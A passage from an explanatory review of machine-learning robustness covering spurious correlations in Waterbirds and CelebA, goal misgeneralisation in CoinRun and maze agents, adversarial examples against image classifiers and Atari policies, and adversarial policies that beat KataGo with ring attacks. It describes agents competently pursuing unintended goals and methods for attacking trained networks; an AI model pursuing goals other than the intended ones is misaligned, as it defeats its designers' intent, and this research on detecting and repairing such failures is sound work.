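The strong penalty made ordinary training much worse for the smallest groups. The network could no longer memorise the exceptions, so training traded accuracy on them for accuracy on the rest. Under group DRO, the same penalty helped, because the network had to learn a rule that worked for all four groups.

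The adjustment in the last row accounts for the model doing worse on new pictures from small groups than on the training pictures from those groups. It adds *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the number of training pictures in the group and *C* is a constant chosen by the experimenter. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land.

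Showing the network all four groups equally often, with the ordinary loss, is a simpler method that achieves much of this improvement. When Sagawa and colleagues searched more widely for good settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with the simpler method and 91.4% with group DRO. On a language task, however, the simpler method scored slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO scored 11 points above ordinary training.

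Group DRO's main practical drawback is that someone has to label the background of every training picture. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned their settings on a separate set of pictures with balanced backgrounds. They acknowledge that tuning would be harder and noisier if that set were as unbalanced as the training data.

The labels don't have to be perfect, though. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the misleading cue was gender, because few of the blond people were men. The researchers replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant labels, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, which was still about twice the 37.8% from ordinary training with the same strong penalty.

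### Working with fewer labels

Waterbirds was still a standard test in 2026, and much of the newer work tries to reduce the need for group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they use these labels in training, only when choosing settings, or not at all. Just Train Twice, which uses them only when choosing settings, trains a network, finds the pictures it got wrong, and trains a second network with extra weight on those pictures. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% for Just Train Twice and 91.4% for group DRO. Other methods retrain only the network's last layer.

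*Mind the Tail* (2026) examines which training pictures to keep when only some can be kept. Its method selects pictures that cover a wide range of visual concepts, and 18.8% of its selection shows birds on the wrong background, compared with under 10% for rival methods. The larger share of these pictures appears to explain only part of the benefit. A random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and a random selection with the same mix of groups as the new method gave 63.7%, still below the method's own score.

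The choice of pictures within each group also mattered. With the mix of groups held fixed, easy pictures gave 64.0% and difficult ones gave 52.2%, low enough to cancel the gain from the better mix. Adding exceptions to a dataset may therefore do little good if the birds in them are hard to make out.

These methods don't help when the training data contain no exceptions. In a version called Waterbirds-100, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so two of the four groups are empty and group DRO has no examples from them to train on. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% on this version, compared with 56.7% for the best earlier method, by giving the network a small set of paired examples showing which differences to ignore.

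The paper also tests a reversed version, in which the background is the right answer and the bird is the misleading cue. The same training pictures fit either task, so a person has to specify which one is intended, as with the stars and moons.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

The correlation is also perfect in CoinRun, the platform game with generated levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 of these levels. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. In the test, the researchers put the coin at a random place the character could reach.

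The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Agents from different training runs behaved the same way.

The agents' scores can be misleading, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a scripted player that only ran and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding lava and monsters.

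Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. When just 2% of the training levels had one, the agents missed the coin much less often in the test, and larger shares helped more. The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) kept the coin towards the right but varied its exact position. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it wherever it was placed in the test.

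Making 2% of the training examples exceptions made a large difference in CoinRun, while 5% still left a large gap in Waterbirds. This is probably partly because a coin is easy to recognise and looks much the same in every level, whereas waterbirds come in many species and poses. CoinRun also probably has thousands of exceptions, too many to memorise easily, while Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land. No experiment has compared the two cases directly, so this explanation is a guess.

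### Mazes, keys and chests

The effect of varied training was weaker in a maze game where the agent controls a mouse looking for cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner, and made the region larger in stages. The agents got better at mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

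In another maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. In the test, the maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training distinguished "find the line" from "find the yellow thing", so the result is better evidence of which cue this kind of agent prefers than of brittleness.

In the last task, agents used keys to open chests. Each chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agents still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them. Sometimes they even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys they were carrying.

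Unlike the other cues, the keys were useful in both versions of the game. The agents had learned to pursue keys as though they were valuable in themselves and not just a means to the reward, and this hurt their performance only when keys were plentiful.

### Wrong goals and lost skills

Langosco and colleagues call these failures *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that after a shift an agent remains competent but pursues something other than the intended goal. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. The Amidar agents that mostly stood still after Witty and colleagues' edits are an example of capability failure. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted the two separately, recording a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck and goal misgeneralisation when it missed the coin but reached the end.

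The distinction matters for safety because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its skill to reach outcomes nobody wanted. It also affects the remedy. An agent that can't clear obstacles needs more practice, but one that clears them and goes to the wrong place needs training in which the right and wrong places differ.

An agent's goal here means a description of its behaviour, and several descriptions can fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agents might have been heading right, or heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent went through it and kept going in all 114 cases, so "move right" was the better description.

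PPO also trains a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and did not change noticeably with whether a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had therefore learned two different cues, neither of which was the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test that compares how well two kinds of explanation predict the agent's path. The first is that the agent is heading for some goal, averaged over all possible goals. The second is that it is following a fixed table of reactions to what is in front of it, averaged over all possible tables. If reward is low but the path is more probable under the first explanation than the second, the failure is goal misgeneralisation.

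They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of artificial path. The test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the old goal location was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that imitated an agent wandering at random after losing its way. This confirms that the definition works in a simple case, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, so for CoinRun they still have to judge by watching what the agents do.

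### The number and variety of levels

Training on more levels reliably helps agents handle new levels of the same kind. Cobbe and colleagues measured this in CoinRun with the small network from the original DQN work and the larger one from IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents completed.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
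|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 100 training levels, the two networks were equally poor on new levels. As training levels were added, the larger network improved faster. At 4,000 levels it had nearly closed the gap and scored 95.9% on new levels. The number of levels needed to close the gap depends on the game as well as the network. In a maze game with limited visibility, closing it took somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 levels.

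*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* extended the test to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap. In one experiment, the levels came in a fixed order and an agent that failed had to start again from the first, which resembles training on an ordinary Atari game. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

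However, these tests kept the coin at the end of every CoinRun level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, far more than agents need to do as well on new levels as on training levels, and the agents still ran past the coin when it was moved. Training on more layouts helped agents handle unfamiliar ones, but agents learned to look for the coin only when the training included levels where it wasn't at the end.

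### Letting the training find the exceptions

Designers can add such levels only if they have thought of the misleading cue in advance. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a way for the training process to find them. It relies on *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score that the agent gets:

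regret = (best possible return on the level) − (the agent's return on the level)

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes and the return for each maze is between 0 and 1. An agent that always goes to the corner averages at most 0.01 less than a perfect agent. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best average, always going to the corner is good enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that training for the average allows an agent to pursue the wrong goal whenever the share of levels that distinguish it from the right goal is no larger than the tolerance (0.02 in this example). The proof shows only that this can happen, and in CoinRun, including 2% of such levels helped greatly.

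In their alternative, a second process chooses the training levels to maximize the agent's regret. Against an agent that always goes to the corner, it would pick only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where regret can be close to 1. To lower its regret, the agent has to learn to find the cheese. If its regret is at most 0.02 on the worst levels, it is within 0.02 of the best possible score on any mixture of levels, including whatever mixture it meets after training.

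Like group DRO, the regret method concentrates training on the cases with the worst results, but it has to search for them, whereas group DRO needs labelled groups. The guarantee also requires that the level generator can produce the revealing levels and that the reward is correct on them. If the generator could only put the cheese in the corner, the search would find no revealing levels.

In experiments on small generated grid worlds, agents trained on a fixed random mixture of levels learned the wrong goal. Existing regret-based methods did better, and the more advanced ones failed less often, but they did not always find the policy that they should find in theory.

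Most of this evidence comes from a few games and one training stage. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained through more than 100 sequences of training stages and each tested on over 250 changed environments. The aim is to predict an agent's behaviour in new settings from how it was trained, which a single demonstration does not make possible.

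### Confounded Atari games

A misleading correlation can also come from something the learner can't see. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) trained DQN agents on recordings of a skilled agent playing twelve Atari games. The skilled agent saw the whole screen, but the researchers hid part of it from the learners. In Pong, they hid the opponent. The skilled agent hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots nearly always worked in the recordings. A learner that can't see the opponent will overrate these shots.

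The learners did very badly. In Pong, the skilled agent scored 20.8 and an ordinary DQN learner scored −20.8. The DQN learner averaged 0.10 over the twelve games, on a scale where random play is 0 and the skilled agent is 1.

However, the misleading recordings may not have been the cause. A DQN agent that played the partly hidden games itself, without recordings, also scored −20.8 in Pong and averaged only 0.13. All the agents trained for a million steps, and the researchers note that the DQN agent usually began to improve after about three million. Giving a learner the same recordings with the full screen visible would help separate the effect of the hidden opponent from the general difficulty of learning by watching.

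The researchers' method, Causal DQN, averaged 1.04 in the same number of steps. When the skilled agent takes an action, the method updates that action's value in the usual way. For every other action, it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next screen it can find. In Pong, this produced a cautious agent that followed the ball and scored 21.0. The games were therefore winnable with part of the screen hidden, although the result doesn't establish why the ordinary learners lost.

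### Planted cues and natural ones

Real data rarely contain cues as strong and tidy as the ones planted in these experiments. *DISCO* (2025) describes the Waterbirds recipe as a way to introduce a "heavy shortcut". Its own version has equal numbers of the two kinds of bird and places 90% of them on matching backgrounds, so results under the name "Waterbirds" don't always come from the same data. *SpurLens* (2025) points out that the training pictures create the correlation that the test removes, whereas a model in ordinary use learns its correlations from natural data.

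SpurLens also tested vision-language models that had not been trained on Waterbirds by asking them whether each picture in the dataset contained a waterbird. All the models still did significantly better with some backgrounds than with others. This suggests that they had learned a similar association from ordinary images, but the paper warns that the pictures' artificial look may also cause errors.

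Sagawa and colleagues' other two datasets are better evidence on this point because nobody planted their cues. In CelebA, the link between gender and hair colour came from the photographs. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Its cue came from the paid writers, who tended to use words like "never" when asked for a contradiction.

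| Dataset | Origin of the cue | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Planted | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Natural | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Natural | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The gap is larger for CelebA than for Waterbirds, so natural correlations can do as much damage as planted ones. But the three tasks differ in many other ways. Researchers also chose these datasets because they suspected a problem, so the figures don't show how large the gap would be in a typical dataset.

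The complaint is also weaker for CoinRun than for the mazes. Langosco and colleagues deliberately fixed the cheese in the corner, but the coin was at the end of every CoinRun level because Cobbe and colleagues had designed the game that way.

Planted cues are simple and known in advance, which is a bigger problem for judging remedies than for showing that shortcuts happen. Waterbirds, for example, has one known cue with two values, which suits methods that need labelled groups. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark often did poorly on another, and concluded that some benchmarks don't measure anything meaningful about a method. They advise practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem, which requires some idea of what the misleading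 cue in their data might be.

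## Searches for the worst-case input

Someone who plants a cue or swaps a background has to guess what might mislead the system. A search for the most harmful change doesn't require this guess, so it can find failures that nobody thought to test for. But its success rate, like that of Xiao and colleagues' search for harmful backgrounds, doesn't show how often the system fails in ordinary use.

### Changes too small to see

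Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They called the results *adversarial examples*. Later researchers more often fix the size of the change and look for the most harmful one:

maximise over δ: *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, δ the change to the pixels and ε the largest change allowed. *L* is the loss of a network with weights θ. The search adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it.

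A small network trained by Szegedy and colleagues classified all of its training digits correctly. Changes found by the search, with a typical size of 0.058 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every digit. Random noise about five times as large caused errors on only 5% of the digits.

A simplified calculation shows why the two differ so much. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of *n* pixels, with weights of about equal size. If every pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction, the total effect is *n* times that of one pixel. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically √*n* times that of one pixel. The usual input for an Atari agent has 28,224 numbers (four frames of 84 by 84 pixels), so the harmful change would have 168 times the effect of a typical random one.

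Some of the changes also worked on other networks. Changes computed for a second small network produced a 20.3% error rate in the first, and those computed for the first produced a 6.6% error rate in the second. Noise of 0.1 caused no errors in either network. The weakness was therefore not entirely an accident of one training run, although most of the changes failed to transfer between these two networks.

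Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied a similar attack to agents playing four Atari games. In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 on the same brightness scale cut the agent's score by half or more. That change is about a quarter of one step in the usual 256 levels, so saving the image in an ordinary format would erase it. An attacker would therefore need access to the numbers entering the network, not just to the screen. When the researchers instead allowed large changes to a few pixels, the attack added a fake ball below the real one in Pong. DQN agents were more vulnerable than agents trained with two other algorithms, but none of the three prevented the attack.

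A search can also choose which actions to take away from an agent. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests this on agents that learned by playing against themselves. The advantage of a searched attack over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a 50-state version of Leduc poker, a small research game, to 4.8 times in a version with 5,531 states.

### Training on mislabelled images

Adversarial examples might simply exploit meaningless quirks of a network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them exploit real patterns in the data that people can't see. For a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, they call a feature *f* useful if it goes along with the label on average:

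E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

The feature is robust if it stays useful after the worst permitted change to the image:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

Suppose a faint pattern has an average value of +0.5 on dogs and −0.5 on cats, and an attacker can shift it by 2 in either direction. Ordinary training rewards a network for using the pattern because it helps classify ordinary photographs. After the attack, however, the pattern averages −1.5 on dogs and +1.5 on cats, so it indicates the wrong class.

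To test whether such patterns exist, the researchers first trained an ordinary network. For each training image, they picked a new class, changed the image very slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the results looked like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

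| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. In that version, every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animals would call ordinary dogs cats and score close to zero. The new network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helps identify real dogs.

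Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that with random labels, a little information about the visible animal can leak into the alteration. This leakage can't explain the result in the last row, where a classifier that relied on the visible animal would give the wrong answer.

But the experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises the broader objection that if the invisible patterns were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn a good general-purpose representation from them alone.

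It is also unclear what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than quirks of how the photographs were collected. If so, a network can rely on the animal itself and still be easy to fool.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

The Atari attacks altered what the agent saw, but an attacker can also be an ordinary player in the game, limited to legal moves. An *adversarial policy* is a strategy trained to make a particular opponent play badly.

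Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such players against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

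The attacker started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program, so the researchers first trained it against early, weaker versions, then moved it to stronger ones with more search as it improved.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. The trick depended on a scoring rule for computer Go that gave KataGo no points for territory where the attacker still had stones. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing early, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

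A new attacker, trained against the corrected program, found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or so before the capture. Against the uncorrected program, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker's training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

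The attacker was a weak player that lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned its strategy by studying its games, then used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin said he still couldn't be confident of winning consistently with that advantage.

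The expert's success shows that the weakness doesn't depend on one memorised sequence of moves or on invisible changes to the input. The trained attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never practised against, and people have since used ring attacks to beat several programs.

The 97.3% win rate comes from games against one specialised opponent, so it doesn't estimate how often KataGo misplays such positions in normal games. Many players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness. Once an attack is public, though, its past frequency is a poor guide to its future frequency, because an opponent can use it in every game.

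### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack in progress. This stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network at only 32 visits. After further training against the repaired networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a variation on the same attack.

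In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. For one defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training the program to beat it. For the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board more directly.

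| Program under attack | Visits per move | Win rate of an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

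The attackers had different amounts of training, so the results in the table aren't a fair ranking of the defences. The defences helped. After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of games to the earlier attackers, and one new attacker that won 81% of games against it at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But each defended program still lost often to at least one new attacker, and most of the successful attacks again involved a ring.

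Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack on the December 2023 network, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it did less well than the ring attack when KataGo searched more.

Ring positions rarely arise when a program plays itself, and they vary in the size of the ring, the stones inside it and the links between its parts. Once people understand the idea, they find the variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo seems to learn them more or less one at a time. In the nine-round experiment, finding a new attack took 18 times as much computation as defending against it.

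Training against a population of varied opponents may be more effective. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in another two-player game by freezing a trained agent and training a second one to beat it. Nearly all the population-based and other two-player methods produced agents that were harder to exploit than an agent trained alone. Nobody appears to have shown that such training would fix the problem in Go.

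The KataGo project switched its own training games to transformer networks in August and September 2026. Tseng and colleagues' results make it doubtful that changing the architecture alone removes the weakness. But their transformer was much less developed than KataGo's, and there seems to be no published attack on the new networks. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former world champion Ke Jie claimed in a livestream that people can beat top programs by "playing dumb", but his claim is weaker evidence than a test.

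### How this relates to reliance on backgrounds

The Go failure looks more like the Amidar agents' trouble with unfamiliar positions than like a cow classifier's reliance on grass, because self-play rarely produces rings and nobody has identified a spurious feature that KataGo follows instead of the right one. KataGo may still use a shortcut. Its developer suggested that the convolutional network judges whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on larger groups. The transformer also failed, which is evidence that convolution isn't the cause, but it could have learned a similar rule.

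The resemblance is closer for image classifiers. Grass and the faint patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues both help predict the label, and ordinary training does nothing to stop a network from using either. But the grass cue fails when a cow is on a beach, whereas a faint pattern in the cow's fur may work just as well there and fail only when somebody tampers with the pixels.

The usual remedy for vulnerability to worst-case inputs is adversarial training, which alters each training image in the most harmful permitted way and trains the network to classify it correctly anyway. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports that this makes networks rely more on spurious features. That suggests vulnerability to worst-case inputs and reliance on spurious features are separate problems. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution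 Robustness* (2026) builds on the 2022 finding, and also lists lower ordinary accuracy among the drawbacks that other researchers have found.

Suppose, for example, that an attacker can change each pixel's brightness by up to 3 units, the detail that identifies a cow's coat amounts to 2 units, and grass differs from sand by 30. The attacker can overwrite the coat detail but not the grass, so training against this attacker makes the network rely less on the coat and more on the grass.

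The outcome depends on what the search can change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' regret method also searches for the worst case, but it can move the cheese to another part of the maze, so it penalises an agent that always runs to the corner. A search limited to tiny changes in brightness can't replace the grass behind a cow, so it can't test how a classifier handles a cow on a different background.

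## Measurements inside the network

Most of the tests so far change the input and record only the output, so they can't show whether a failure comes from the representation or the readout. Researchers have therefore measured what the representation contains, and sometimes altered it to see whether the behaviour changes.

### Missing, ignored or tangled

In the Waterbirds task, let *b* be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let *g* be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The core feature, *b*, is missing if the representation contains only *g*. It is ignored if the representation contains both but the readout computes something like *b* + 3*g*, which always has the same sign as *g*. It is tangled if no internal number depends on the bird alone, for example if the network stores *b* + *g* and *b* + 3*g*.

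A new readout can't recover a missing feature, but it can easily recover an ignored one by giving *g* a weight of zero. It can also untangle the stored numbers in this example, because 3(*b* + *g*) − (*b* + 3*g*) = 2*b*. This subtraction removes the background but adds up the errors in the stored numbers. If each stored number has an independent, bell-shaped error with a typical size of 0.5, the combination identifies the bird correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 98% for a network that stores *b* directly with the same error. The best readout may therefore keep some of the background's influence to reduce the error. A real network may also mix the two features in ways that no weighted sum can undo.

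Two measurements together can distinguish these cases. One is to fit a new readout on balanced data, where the background doesn't predict the bird. The other is to swap the background and see how much the new readout's output changes.

| Core feature | Accuracy of the new readout | Effect of swapping the background |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Close to guessing | Small, since the background no longer helps |
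| Ignored | About as high as after training without the misleading cue | Small |
| Tangled | Better than the old readout, but lower than it could be | Still substantial |

The swap is necessary because a poorly represented core feature would also give middling accuracy.

### Refitting the readout

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made the first of these measurements on several standard datasets. Their procedure has four steps:

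1. Train a network in the ordinary way on data with a misleading cue.
2. Discard its readout and freeze every other layer.
3. Assemble a small balanced set from held-out data, by keeping all of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group.
4. Fit a new readout to the frozen representations of these examples, then measure worst-group accuracy.

The new readout is a logistic regression. If *z* is the representation of a picture, the estimated probability of a waterbird is

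1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*w*·*z* + *c*))),

where the weights *w* and the constant *c* are the only numbers that the fitting can change. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them to zero, which lets the readout drop features that don't help. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted ten readouts to different balanced samples and averaged their weights.

The table compares the results with figures for group DRO, which trains the whole network to perform well on the group where it does worst. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the misleading cue is the mention of a demographic group such as women or Muslims.

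| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary readout | Worst group, new readout | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

A new readout can't add information to the frozen layers, so they must already have contained the information behind these gains. On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the failure came from a readout that gave the core feature too little weight. Average accuracy, weighted as before, fell by about 4 points on both datasets, as expected when a readout stops using a cue that usually works.

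Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on ordinary Waterbirds scored 73.8% on the worst group in the usual test and 93.7% on grey. A network trained with no exceptions scored 38.4% and 94% on the same two tests. Both grey-background scores are close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds, so the networks could identify the birds once the background no longer interfered. A network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much like *b* + 3*g* in the example.

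The same method helps to explain why group DRO works. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with group DRO before and after refitting the readout. On Waterbirds, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% after ordinary training, but changed it only from 90.6% to 90% after group DRO. Across all the paper's datasets, no special training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had new readouts. Group DRO therefore seems to help mostly by producing a better readout, although it adjusts every layer.

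### Knowledge from earlier training

The Waterbirds result is weakened by the network's earlier training on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues took an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds and fitted only a new readout to the balanced data. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% when the other layers had also trained on Waterbirds. A larger network with more pretraining scored 94% without Waterbirds training and 94.3% with it. So the network had most of the useful information about birds before it trained on the misleading backgrounds. The experiment shows that training on Waterbirds didn't destroy this information, but it is poor evidence that a network learns the core feature while a misleading cue is available.

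Networks trained from random weights are a better test. Kirichenko and colleagues trained them on "Dominoes", pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half, which determined the right answer. When the digit matched the answer in every training picture, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on the worst group. A new readout could still classify the bottom half accurately when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. When the digit matched the answer in 99% of training pictures, a new readout did nearly as well on cars and trucks as a network trained without the misleading digit.

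The core feature can therefore be effectively missing, but in these experiments this happened only with a perfect correlation and a large difference in difficulty between the two features. According to the theoretical paper *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the core features only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones.

Refitting is also less effective for texture than for backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new readout for an ImageNet network using the repainted pictures from Geirhos and colleagues' texture experiments. The network's share of shape answers rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81.4% from training every layer on the same pictures. Better weighting of the existing features explains only a small part of the gain from full training, and the rest required changes deeper in the network.

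### Evidence of tangling

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers digitally added patches to some of the malignant pictures to create the missing group.

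| Group | Ordinary readout | New readout |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The new readout gave a weight of zero to 96% of the features, but some of those it kept responded to both the lesion and the patch. One such feature responded to the lesion in pictures without a patch, but to the patch instead in pictures that had one. Le and colleagues conclude that refitting reduces reliance on the patches without eliminating it. They base this on maps of where each feature responds, and warn that such maps may be inaccurate and that the finding may not hold for other datasets.

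The accuracy figures are ambiguous too. With the ordinary readout, the network did equally badly on malignant lesions with and without patches, so the patches can't explain most of those errors. The training data contained over seven times as many benign lesions as malignant ones, while the balanced set contained equal numbers. Much of the improvement could come simply from the new readout classifying more lesions as malignant, which would also explain why it got more of the unpatched benign lesions wrong.

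Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured tangling more directly, using Dominoes pictures with a digit above a photograph of an object. They replaced the object with one from another picture and recorded how much the network's output changed, then did the same for the digit. The core feature's share of the total effect is

share = (change from swapping the object) ÷ (change from swapping the object + change from swapping the digit),

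averaged over many pictures. If swapping the object changes the output by 3 units and swapping the digit changes it by 1, the share is 75%.

| Network | Core feature's share |
|---|---|
| Trained with digits that don't predict the answer | 95.6% |
| Trained with misleading digits | 69.9% |
| Same, with a new readout | 81.6% |
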